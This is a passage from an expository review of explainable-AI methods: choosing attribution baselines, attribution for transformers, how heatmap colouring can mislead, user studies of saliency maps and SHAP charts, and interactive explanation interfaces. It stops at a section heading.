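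The explanation also depends on which output is being explained. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Fur texture might be important for separating the two breeds but irrelevant for telling a dog from a cat. Standard saliency maps explain one class at a time, but most methods can explain a comparison if they are applied to the difference between two class scores.

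### Choosing the baseline and the segments

If the baseline were (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output would already be 1 at the baseline. There would be no increase to divide, so both Shapley values and integrated gradients would give each feature 0. The model and the prediction would be the same, but the comparison would be with a photograph that already shows the ears.

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline whose score is close to zero, and for image classifiers they use a black image. A black baseline can mislead, because integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so a black pixel always scores 0, even if the classifier recognised a black dog by its colour. Sarpong and Commey consider an all-black baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They also cite work in which switching from a zero to an average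 baseline reversed the sign of the scores for most features.

No baseline is neutral for every purpose, so some methods average over several. Expected gradients draws baselines from the training data. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues shuffled each sequence repeatedly, which preserves the mix of letters but destroys their order, and averaged the results. They recommend first deciding what difference the explanation should measure.

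Methods that remove parts of the input must also choose what to put in their place. An image of a dog with a grey patch in the middle is unlike the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because the covered part mattered. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* fills the gap with realistic generated content. This helps only if that content leaves out the evidence. If the generator replaces a missing ear with another ear, the score will not fall and the ear will look unimportant.

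For LIME, the segments also limit what an explanation can show. If a segment contains both the edge of a tumour and healthy tissue, both get the same score. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes how LIME's default segmentation algorithm, Quick-Shift, groups pixels by similarity without identifying objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise and partly hidden objects produce poor segments, and lets users draw their own. A specialist can then test a whole lesion as one unit, but might also draw only the regions they expect to matter. XRAI (2019) avoids part of the problem by computing integrated gradients for individual pixels, then adding them up within segments.

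### Transformers and vision-language models

For convolutional networks, Sarpong and Commey list Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, RISE and a few others as the methods research has settled on. Their list does not include plain gradients or guided backpropagation. LIME is also still used, as in the 2026 work on documents.

Many newer image models are transformers, the type of network that also underlies large language models. An image transformer cuts the photograph into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. In every layer, each token gathers information from the others:

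new tokenᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is the information from token j, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share of it that token i receives. For each token i, the weights add up to one.

Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP work on transformers without changes, because they use only the model's output. Integrated gradients also works, since the network is differentiable. Grad-CAM has to be adapted by choosing a layer and arranging its tokens back into a grid.

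Attention weights are convenient to use as attributions because they are never negative, the model already computes them, and they are easy to draw over the patches. However, they show only how much information moved, not how it affected the output. If one token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, while another has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 10, the entire result comes from the second. The weights are also not specific to a class, so the same weights would have to explain both "boxer" and "tiger cat". After several layers, a token also contains information from many patches, not only the one where it started.

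In the best-known evidence against attention as explanation, recounted by Sarpong and Commey, researchers substituted quite different weights and still got nearly the same predictions. The weights are therefore not the only possible account of a prediction, but the model may still have used them, just as the ears may have mattered at (1, 1) even though the output is also 1 at (0, 1). Wiegreffe and Pinter take a middle position, treating attention as one plausible explanation that needs testing.

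Two methods try to turn attention into something more useful. Attention rollout combines the weights of all L layers by multiplying their matrices:

Ã = Πₗ (A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)/2

The identity matrix I represents the part of each token that passes through a layer unchanged. Rollout traces how information flows from the patches to the final layer, but its map is still the same for every class. Transformer Attribution, from 2021, starts from one class score and sends it back through the attention layers and the rest of the network, so it can produce different maps for the dog and the cat. Attention weights are therefore useful as part of an attribution but work poorly as one on their own.

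A vision-language model takes a picture and text, such as a question about the picture, and writes an answer, so the method has to score words as well as image patches. A follow-up to Transformer Attribution handles both. Grad-CAM works for any output with a gradient, and Selvaraju and colleagues had already applied it to captions and to answers about pictures in 2016.

An answer of several words has no single class score. One solution is to hold the answer fixed and explain its log-probability, which is a sum over its words:

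log P(answer) = Σₜ log P(wordₜ | picture, question, earlier words)

An attribution for one word can miss the picture's influence on earlier words. Once a model has written "golden", it may hardly need the picture to continue with "retriever". An attribution for "retriever" alone could then give the dog almost no credit, although the dog was the reason for "golden". Attributions can also be small when the baseline is a blank picture, because a model asked for the colour of a banana may answer "yellow" even without seeing one.

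Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem. The same prompt can lead to different answers, and computing gradients for the largest models takes a lot of computing power. Companies offer many of the strongest models only through their own servers, without access to gradients or attention weights. That leaves methods that remove parts of the input, such as LIME, which would need 1,000 paid requests to explain one answer if it used 1,000 altered copies of the input.

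## How scores become a picture and how people read it

An attribution method produces numbers, which software must turn into colours to make a picture. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) calls this step "surprisingly nuanced" and warns that it can strongly affect the impression a map gives. Papers do not always report how they did this conversion. For example, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that Simonyan and colleagues did not disclose how they scaled the maps in their 2013 paper.

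### From a score to a colour

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) sets out a common recipe, taken from SmoothGrad. Software drops the signs of the scores, adds up the three colour values of each pixel, caps the highest results and rescales everything to between 0 and 1. Some designers then hide whatever falls below a threshold. The table follows four places in a photograph of a dog, with one made-up score each:

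| Step | Head | Collar | Grass | One stray pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the method | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Drop the sign | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cap at 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Divide by the maximum | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hide values below 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The collar counted against the label, but without its sign, its score looks like moderate evidence for the label. Smilkov and colleagues dropped signs because the sign of a gradient can depend on the background. A dark ball on a bright background tends to get negative gradients, and a white ball on a dark background positive ones. Ignoring the sign gave them clearer maps of natural photographs. But with Shapley values or occlusion, a negative score means that the part lowered the output, and a map without signs hides this. The alternative is to draw positive and negative scores in different colours.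 *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows its maps with and without signs.

Capping limits the effect of the few pixels whose gradients are far higher than the rest. Without the cap, the dog's head in the table would end up at 0.06, too dark to notice. Smilkov and colleagues found that whole maps could come out almost entirely black, and they set the cap at the 99th percentile. In a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, about 500 pixels then get the same brightest colour, even if one of them scored a hundred times higher than another.

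Scaling each map to its own maximum score removes more information than any other step. Suppose two regions of one photograph score 0.02 and 0.01, and two regions of another score 0.8 and 0.4. Dividing by the maximum turns both pairs into (1, 0.5), so the maps look identical although the scores differ by a factor of 40. Some software also subtracts the minimum, which turns both pairs into (1, 0) and makes the weaker region disappear. Either way, a reader comparing maps cannot tell which predictions had strong support from the highlighted region and which had hardly any.

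A common scale for all images avoids this. In *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022), maps drawn on an absolute colour scale are visibly dimmer when the scores are low. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes its limits from the scores of a whole set of images, so a region appears only if it stands out across the set. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) compared both approaches on maps of visual concepts, using images with artificial tags. For the two tags the model had learned reliably, a version with fixed limits matched the tag's location best or nearly best. However, weak maps can look blank on a common scale. Printing the maximum score beside each map would keep the pattern visible and still show how strong it is.

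### Enlarging, smoothing and choosing colours

Grad-CAM's 7 × 7 grid contains 49 scores. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each score covers a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Software usually fills in intermediate values, which turns the blocks into soft blobs. Grad-CAM computed nothing finer than the original grid, even if the edge of a blob seems to follow the outline of the dog's head.

Smoothing can mean averaging the maps from several noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, or blurring the finished map. Blurring doesn't change the scores, but it spreads colour onto neighbouring pixels, including some that scored zero. For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the pixel range and found little visible change beyond 50 copies. They chose these values by looking at the results, because they had no correct map to compare them with. *Training Feature Attribution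 for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings. Smilkov and colleagues also admit that the speckles in a raw map may be accurate. If they are, a smooth map hides the fact that scattered pixels determine the prediction.

Multiplying each pixel's score by the pixel's value in the photograph also gives a sharper picture. The sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white shows up in the product even if the scores contain no edge. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* argues against the practice for this reason. Smilkov and colleagues are more tolerant of it because, in a linear model, a pixel's weight times its value is exactly what the pixel adds to the model's output.

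These steps can combine to show readers a clear boundary between regions that the method scored almost equally. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) includes the code for one set of its overlays. The code separates scores above 75% of the maximum from the rest, blurs them, and gives them a weight of 0.8 and the others a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the blur, a score at 76% of the maximum ends up about three times as high on the colour scale as a score at 74%.

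The same code uses a colour map called jet, which runs from blue through green and yellow to red. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) argues that jet's many colours make maps confusing and prefers viridis, which runs from dark purple to yellow, but this is an opinion, not a test result. When the colours are laid over the photograph at 50% opacity, pure red becomes dark red over a black pixel and pink over a white one, so two places with the same score look different.

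### Reading coloured words

Highlighted text is good for testing how people read colours, because researchers can freely vary the colour of each word. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short review sentences each, with the words shaded in red. Participants rated how important one word had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The scores that set the shading were random, so a word's length or meaning gave no clue to its importance.

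Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so readers took in the main message. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in short sentences and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning were also rated higher. The researchers repeated the study with 25 German speakers and then with 60 people who saw real scores from integrated gradients. Word length distorted the ratings in all three studies, while most of the other effects appeared in only one or two.

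In both English studies, participants judged colours in relation to each other. They rated a word lower when other words in the sentence were darker, even if its own shade stayed the same. A common colour scale may therefore help less than its designers hope, because readers have no fixed idea of what "very red" means. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that the words directly beside a word also change how important it seems, and that left and right neighbours have different effects.

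Schuff and colleagues then replaced the shading with a small bar for each word. All the bars had the same width and a visible top and bottom. The effect of word length disappeared, but the other words' scores still had an influence, although the researchers had expected the bars to remove it.

### Colour maps and visual impairment

Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested whether a colour map that colour-blind people can read improves heatmaps. They based the experiment on CUE, their model of how people understand explanations, and recruited 455 people online, of whom 78 reported a visual impairment, mostly colour blindness. Each participant saw 16 images with heatmaps from one of three attribution methods, judged whether the AI's prediction was correct, and rated their confidence, their effort and how efficiently they could work.

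The heatmaps used three colour maps. BWR runs from blue through white to red, Coolwarm is a softer blue-to-red scale, and Cividis runs from blue to yellow and is meant for people with colour vision deficiency. The table shows how much worse the ratings given by participants with impairments were than those given by the others. A value of 0 means no difference, and 1 would mean that every participant without an impairment gave a better rating than every participant with one.

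| Colour map | Gap in confidence | Gap in effort | Gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWR | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Cividis | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Coolwarm | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The gap remained with Cividis and was larger than with BWR. One possible reason is that BWR marks zero with white, while Cividis has no neutral midpoint, which makes positive and negative scores harder to separate. However, the ranking of the colour maps is uncertain because Labarta and colleagues tested for a gap within each colour map but did not test whether the gaps differed.

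Accuracy averaged 51.4%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and did not differ between the colour maps or between the two groups of participants. Because participants did little better than guess, the task could not show whether a better colour map would have helped.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 evaluations of explanations with users. Only three discussed colour blindness, and only one, an earlier study by Labarta's group, included people who reported a visual impairment. Changing the colour map does not help readers who cannot see the picture at all.

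### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

For tabular data, the main choice is which kind of chart to use. The SHAP library offers a plain bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot. The force plot shows all contributions on a single line, with the features that raise the prediction opposite those that lower it. The waterfall and force plots also show that the contributions add up to the prediction. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, expected this extra information to help.

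They ran two experiments with 546 participants in total, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw explanations of predicted house prices in Boston, based on 12 features such as the crime rate and the number of rooms. Each person used two of the three charts and answered nine questions about each. Two questions asked which features mattered most, four asked about the direction of an effect and three required adding up contributions. The regression from the first experiment implies the following rates of correct answers for a typical participant:

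| Type of question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Direction of an effect | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| Adding up contributions | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot had no reliable overall advantage over the bar chart, even on questions where it should have had one. Participants did worse with the force plot and found it less informative. They did worse mainly when it was the first chart they saw, which suggests that people can learn to read it, perhaps with the help of an easier chart.

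For the second experiment, Collaris and colleagues redesigned the two complex charts so that the waterfall plot read from top to bottom and the force plot placed positive contributions on the right. Neither change brought a notable improvement. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend bar charts. This is reasonable when readers want to know which features mattered, but the low scores in the other two rows show that a simple chart does not solve the larger problem of interpretation.

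Participants' familiarity with charts made no clear difference to how well they did, and in the combined data those who knew more about AI did slightly worse. Chromik's *Making SHAP Rap* also notes that even machine-learning experts struggle to interpret these charts.

### Where, but not what

Suppose one classifier recognises boxer dogs by the shape of the muzzle and another by a leather collar that most boxers in its training photographs wore. If the dog is small in the picture, the muzzle and collar can fall within the same patch. Covering that patch removes the evidence for both classifiers, so an occlusion map looks the same for each, even though the second will fail on a boxer without a collar. A finer map could separate the collar from the muzzle, but not the muzzle's shape from its colour, because both occupy the same pixels.

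A saliency map therefore shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not what the model detected there. Other techniques try to show this. *Feature Accentuation*, for example, alters a photograph to exaggerate whatever a chosen part of the network responds to.

The same limit makes it risky to treat a sensible-looking map as proof of a correct answer. A classifier that confuses boxers with bulldogs will highlight the dog whether it gets the breed right or wrong. Imagine that it is right 80% of the time, and that its maps highlight the dog in 95% of the correct cases and 90% of the wrong ones. Once we see the colour on the dog, the probability that the label is correct becomes

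0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 0.81

The map raised it by one percentage point. This may partly explain why participants in the colour-map experiment did so badly, since their task was to judge whether a prediction was correct. They gave one of the two possible answers about two-thirds of the time, regardless of which was right. Their average confidence was 73%.

Readers also interpret a map to fit their own reasoning. In the experiment by Schuff and colleagues, one participant saw a full stop shaded red but gave it a 3 out of 7 because they couldn't see why punctuation would be important. But the question was about the model, which may well rely on punctuation. This habit is a particular problem when people are looking for faults, because they discount evidence that the model works in an unexpected way.

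### Facts that the picture does not contain

One question in the house-price experiments was what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The correct answer was that the chart does not show this, but 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall in line with the feature's score. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one, and it does not reliably show what changing the feature would do. In the earlier example with the ears and the snout, each feature had a Shapley value of 0.5, but a small increase in either would have left the output at 1. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants used common sense about houses, for instance that more crime lowers prices, and mistook it for knowledge of the model.

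Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied this kind of mistake directly. They showed 200 people, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, four types of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease:

- *Feature importance* is a chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.
- A *decision surface* is a picture of how the prediction changes with two measurements.
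- A *counterfactual* names a change that would alter the prediction.
- The *model architecture* is the full structure of the model.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements. The explanation showed whether one was true or false. The other sounded relevant, but the correct answer was that the explanation didn't give enough information to judge it. For example, the feature importance chart shows that the model relies on insulin, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

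Participants did best on the stated facts with the decision surface (85% correct) and feature importance (68%), compared with 53% for the counterfactual and 50% for the architecture. On the unanswerable statements, they did best with the counterfactual (39%). The paper's regression implies roughly 27% for the architecture, 24% for the decision surface and 20% for feature importance, so participants most often misread the two types they understood best.

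Xuan and colleagues conclude that ease of understanding encourages over-interpretation, but their data only partly support this. People did significantly worse on the unanswerable statements with feature importance and the decision surface than with the counterfactual, but not significantly worse than with the architecture, which they found hard to understand. People who understood more of the stated facts did not over-interpret more, either. The safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation shows does not protect people from reading too much into it.

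People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly on stated facts, but less confident on the unanswerable statements. This reversal was significant for statements about feature importance and the architecture. A designer who asks users whether they feel sure of their interpretation could therefore get the most confident answers from users who are wrong.

Some of the errors may come from the test itself, because people who expect a question to have an answer may be reluctant to say it has none. Participants chose that reply about 1.9 times on average, although it was correct for four of the eight statements. But outside an experiment, nobody offers users that option.

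### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a crossbow works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) examined whether local explanations of an AI model create the same illusion about the model as a whole.

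Participants played private lenders who saw a table of 16 loan requests with a predicted risk of default for each. Red shading marked the entries that raised the predicted risk and blue shading marked those that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger Shapley values. Participants could load new requests and enter made-up ones. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked, predicted its output in eight test questions and saw how well they had done. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people took part with a moderator present and 107 took part alone online. Only the online group first saw the predictions without shading.

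| Average self-rating | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the predictions alone | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations increased people's sense of understanding, but the later stages reduced it to below where it started. On the eight-question test, participants with a moderator got 2.85 questions right on average and those online got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing. Participants had learned something about the model, but far less than their ratings suggested.

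In the moderated group, writing an explanation was enough to lower the ratings, as in the original psychological studies. Online, the ratings fell significantly only when people saw their results, and that drop could partly reflect disappointment at a low score. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any shading, so the pictures are not the sole cause of the overconfidence. Since everyone took the test after using the explanations, the study cannot show how much the shading helped.

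Online participants also spent less time exploring the explanations, averaging 3.8 minutes compared with 9.8 minutes in the moderated group. Chromik (2021) reports in his dissertation, *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, that the online group understood less but felt more confident. He attributes this to quick, intuitive thinking. One group came from a university mailing list and the other from a crowdworking site, so haste may not fully explain the difference. But most people who see such explanations at work will have no moderator to slow them down.

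### What pictures do well

Some of the experimental results favour pictures. Colour strength was the main influence on how people rated highlighted words. Untrained readers could usually pick out the most important features from a bar chart. Of the four explanations that Xuan and colleagues tested, the decision surface was the most pictorial and conveyed its stated facts best. Participants found it and the feature importance chart easier to understand than the other two.

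The evidence that pictures are faster is weaker. Xuan and colleagues recorded 3.08 minutes for the decision surface and 2.94 minutes for the counterfactual. These times include answering the questions, so they would not reveal an advantage in the first few seconds. Speed also has a drawback if it encourages the quick confidence that Chromik observed.

Pictures have their clearest advantage in showing when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Chromik points out that the wolf classifier described earlier relied on snow, which its promising accuracy figures did not reveal. He also mentions a system for dermatologists that had learned to treat rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer. Almost any reader would notice the problem if a map highlighted the ruler.

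Saliency maps work well for such errors because the reader only has to see where the evidence lies. Dropping signs or rescaling the scores does not move the colour from the snow to the animal, so the error stays visible through most of the drawing steps. The reader also doesn't need to judge the scores exactly. The method fails when a model uses the right region in the wrong way, or when the reader does not know which regions should matter.

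Text can supply some of what pictures leave out. In *Making SHAP Rap*, Chromik cites earlier findings that people understand visual cues better when a written rationale accompanies them. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating the limits of an explanation and adding a second explanation of a different type. For example, a caption under a SHAP bar chart could warn that the bars do not show what would happen if a value changed.

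## What users can do with an interactive explanation

An interactive explanation changes in response to what its user does. A doctor can only study the colours of a static heatmap of a chest X-ray. With an interactive version, the doctor might also hide the weaker scores, cover part of the scan and run the model again, or type a question.

Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, define an explanation user interface as all the outputs of an XAI system "that the user can directly interact with". Their review also includes many static interfaces, which a strict reading of this definition would exclude, so in practice the term covers any screen that presents an explanation.

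*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (Bertrand, Viard and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 48 user studies of interactive explanations and sorted the techniques into three groups. Selective techniques let users choose what they see, mutable ones let them change something and watch the effect, and dialogic ones let them have a conversation. Correcting the model doesn't fit easily into these groups because it alters the model itself. Chromik and Butz treat it as a separate kind of interaction, called control.

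### Seven operations on a heatmap

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a 0.82 probability of pneumonia. A heatmap highlights a cloudy patch in the lung and, more weakly, a metal letter in the corner that marks the left or right side of the body. Staff place these markers by hand, so a model could learn how a particular hospital places them. The doctor wants to know whether the marker influenced the prediction.

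The simplest thing a user can do is ask for detail. When the doctor points at a region, the interface shows its name and score, say 0.30 for the cloudy patch and 0.20 for the marker, which restores numbers that the colouring removed. Chromik and Butz recommend progressive disclosure, in which the first view is simple and the rest appears on request. In one music recommender they describe, a "Why?" button opens a bar chart, and another button opens a more detailed scatter plot.

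A filter hides part of the explanation. If the doctor moves a slider to hide all scores below 0.25, the marker disappears and the map looks medically sensible, although the model has not changed. Someone who stops at the first tidy picture will miss the marker, which reappears when they move the slider back.

To find out whether the marker matters in general, the doctor can compare this map with those of other scans side by side. If the marker is highlighted in most scans labelled pneumonia, the model has probably learned to use it. The comparison is fair only if all the maps share a colour scale.

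Unlike these operations, changing the input tests the model on something new. When the doctor covers the marker, the probability falls from 0.82 to 0.60, which is direct evidence that the marker mattered, unless the model is just reacting to an unusual-looking image. This is occlusion by hand, but the doctor can also cover several regions at once, which would have revealed the redundancy in the earlier example of the ears and the snout.

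With tabular data, users can edit the input through a what-if tool. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, let participants edit a defendant's profile and watch the AI's prediction change. Such a tool shows what the model would output for a different record, but not what would happen in the world if the person's circumstances changed.

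The doctor can also keep the scan and switch the class being explained to another, such as "enlarged heart". The colour should then move towards the heart. If the map stays the same for every class, as it nearly does with guided backpropagation, it cannot explain why the model chose pneumonia.

A user might follow up by asking, "Would the result change without the marker?" To answer properly, the software has to translate the question into an operation, here covering the marker and running the classifier again. A chatbot that answered from general knowledge about X-rays could sound just as convincing without running the classifier.

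Finally, the doctor can correct the model. A temporary correction excludes the marker from one prediction. A lasting one requires retraining, for example with a penalty for relying on the wrong pixels:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ mᵢRᵢ²

Here mᵢ is 1 for each pixel the doctor marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, Rᵢ is the pixel's attribution, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the attribution isn't faithful, training can remove the marker from the heatmap while the model still uses the marker. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) reviews how explanations can help people correct models.

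### From debugging tools to chatbots

In the 1970s, MYCIN's "WHY" command let doctors question the program. Machine learning made programs harder to correct, because users could no longer find the faulty rule and rewrite it. Explanatory debugging, which Kulesza and colleagues set out in 2015, gives users an explanation they can edit. Their tool, EluciDebug, sorted messages into topics, showed which words led to each choice and let users change the words' weights. According to *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024), the interactivity made users better at understanding the system and correcting its mistakes.

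Another line of tools comes from visual analytics, which combines computation with interactive charts so that people can explore data. Most of these tools serve data scientists, but some serve people with no technical training. The table includes three that Chromik and Butz describe:

| Tool | What goes in | What the user can do | What the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EluciDebug | Text messages | Change the weights of words | Why a message went to the wrong topic, and how to fix it |
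| Prospector | Data records and trained models | Change values and open partial dependence plots | Which features drive a prediction, and what to improve in the model |
| Gamut | A model and its data | Move between one prediction and the whole model, and find similar cases | Whether one case fits the model's general behaviour |
| Admissions tool by Cheng and colleagues | A university applicant's record | Adjust each value | How the predicted decision depends on the applicant's details |

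Prospector helps users find and check improvements, but they have to make the changes in other software. EluciDebug combines both steps.

Interactive explanations of images are rarer. One tool in Chromik and Butz's review helps doctors analyse chest X-rays and has an "urgent" mode that shows only high-confidence explanations in a simpler form. Other researchers have put interactive saliency maps into virtual reality to explain how an AI agent behaves.

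Chromik's own tool, SHAPRap, is designed for people without technical training. It shades a table of loan requests by Shapley value and places charts beside it that show how each feature value usually contributes. Orange circles flag unusual scores, and pointing at an element brings up a written explanation. Sixteen people explored it for 10 to 15 minutes and then predicted the model's output for six requests. Eleven felt they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven did better than random guessing. The study had no static version for comparison, so it doesn't show whether interactivity helped.

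Language models let users ask questions in their own words. TalkToModel, from 2023, answers typed questions about a model's predictions on tabular data by running the matching operations. In *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025), the user instead types what a chart seems to show. A language model turns the statement into a precise claim, and the software then highlights the relevant parts of the chart or draws a more suitable one.

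In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot and writes that blood pressure raises the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. The software then shows the patients in two groups, those whose prediction blood pressure raised and those whose prediction it lowered, and the second group is larger. In a trial with 25 people, participants who had missed an error in their first reading noticed it 56% of the time after seeing the new display. The trial had no control group, so some might have noticed the error just by looking again.

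### How many interfaces are interactive

Reviews disagree about whether most explanation interfaces are interactive, largely because they searched for different things. Cappuccio and colleagues counted 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. But their search terms, "interface" and "interact", would have missed many studies that only showed people a heatmap.

In *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) counted 44 papers with interactive interfaces and 42 with static ones among the 85 that described their designs; one paper used both. This count may overstate the share of interactive designs because the search terms included variations on "interactive information system". The most common interactive interfaces were dashboards (21), which display several kinds of information on one screen. Only four were chatbots, but the search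 ended in January 2024 and so missed most of the recent work with language models.

Other reviewers, including Bertrand and colleagues, describe static explanations as predominant. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) say in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* that most explanations are still one-way and delivered all at once. Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) add in *From Explainable to Interactive AI* that research focuses mostly on explaining AI systems to people and often overlooks letting people adapt them.

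These are general judgements rather than counts, but they are probably right for the field as a whole. Very few XAI papers include tests of explanations with people, and researchers who are only proposing a new attribution method have little reason to build an interface. Chromik also points out that widely used software such as SHAP produces dense charts without interactive features.

### Heatmaps, concepts and prototypes of birds

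*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) examined what people do with interactive explanations of images. The 24 participants saw three types of explanation for a model that identifies birds. A heatmap coloured the important regions of the photograph. A concept explanation used a bar chart to show the importance of named parts, such as wings. A prototype explanation matched regions of the photograph with important regions from the training images.

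Each type came in a static version and three interactive versions:

- *Filtering* used a slider to hide or show parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- *Overlays* named a part of the bird, or marked its position, when the user pointed at the explanation.
- *Counterfactuals* let the user change the bird through six menus, for example by making a red wing blue, and updated the explanation and the prediction.

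Participants had about two minutes with each of the 12 explanations and named the most and least important parts of the bird. Overall, they preferred overlays to the static version and to counterfactuals. Overlays also made it easier to connect highlighted pixels with parts of the bird. Twelve people said filtering made the explanations less overwhelming. However, participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions.

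Participants had the most trouble with counterfactuals. Six menus with two options each produce 64 possible images, which left less than two seconds per image. Half of the 24 participants found counterfactuals overwhelming, and 11 struggled to separate the effects of different edits. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying the next. Yet 20 found counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, and six also used them to make sense of confusing concept charts.

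Panigrahi and colleagues recommend fewer options, a default view that works without interaction, and perhaps a limit of one edit at a time. That limit would make cause and effect clearer, but it would stop a doctor from covering two regions together to see whether they supply the same evidence. It might be better to start with single edits and offer combinations on request.

The explanations were mock-ups made for the study, so the results show how people handle the controls but not whether they would learn anything true about a working model. All participants had academic or research affiliations. Some versions also differed in more than interactivity. For instance, the heatmap filter replaced the colour scale with a plain mask.

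Another risk, according to Panigrahi and colleagues, is that users may keep editing the explanation until it matches what they already believe. The doctor in the X-ray example could do this with the slider alone.

### Comparing explanation methods on fishing vessels

Interaction can also help users see when explanation methods contradict each other. Tools such as ExplainExplore, GALE and Visagreement already let users compare attributions. *Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) adds if-then rules to the comparison. Its model is a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees to classify a fishing vessel's movement as forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. The model uses nine features, such as speed and distance from port, and is 97% accurate.

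The interface shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME side by side. Each method has a heatmap with a row for every feature and a column for every range of values. A cell is red if values in that range support the class and blue if they count against it. The size of the square in each cell shows how many of the 9,515 rules extracted from the forest use that range. A large square in a dark red cell is a sign that the rules and the method agree, while one in a blue cell means that they contradict each other. Users can switch methods and change the number of ranges to look for such contradictions.

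High speed counted as evidence for forward movement in all the methods. The methods differed on curvature, which is low when a vessel travels in a straight line. Low curvature counted against forward movement in TreeSHAP, but for it in Kernel SHAP, LIME and the rules. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues prefer the majority result because it fits how vessels move. They suggest that TreeSHAP may have picked up a complex interaction between features.

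Comparing the methods is useful because a user who saw only TreeSHAP would have missed the contradiction. But the user can't tell from knowledge of vessels which explanation matches the model, because an accurate model may still use one feature in an odd way. The agreement among most of the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, since Kernel SHAP and LIME work in a similar way, both fitting a linear model to altered inputs. A what-if test would be more informative, because the user could lower the curvature of several vessels and see whether the probability of forward movement rises.

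Kathirgamanathan and colleagues propose that experts use such contradictions to correct training labels, constrain the rules or give less weight to an unreliable explanation method. Giving a method less weight only because its output looks implausible is risky, because an implausible explanation may be the first sign of a fault in the model. The case study included no test with users, so we don't know whether experts would find these contradictions themselves or resolve them correctly.

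### Static and interactive versions compared

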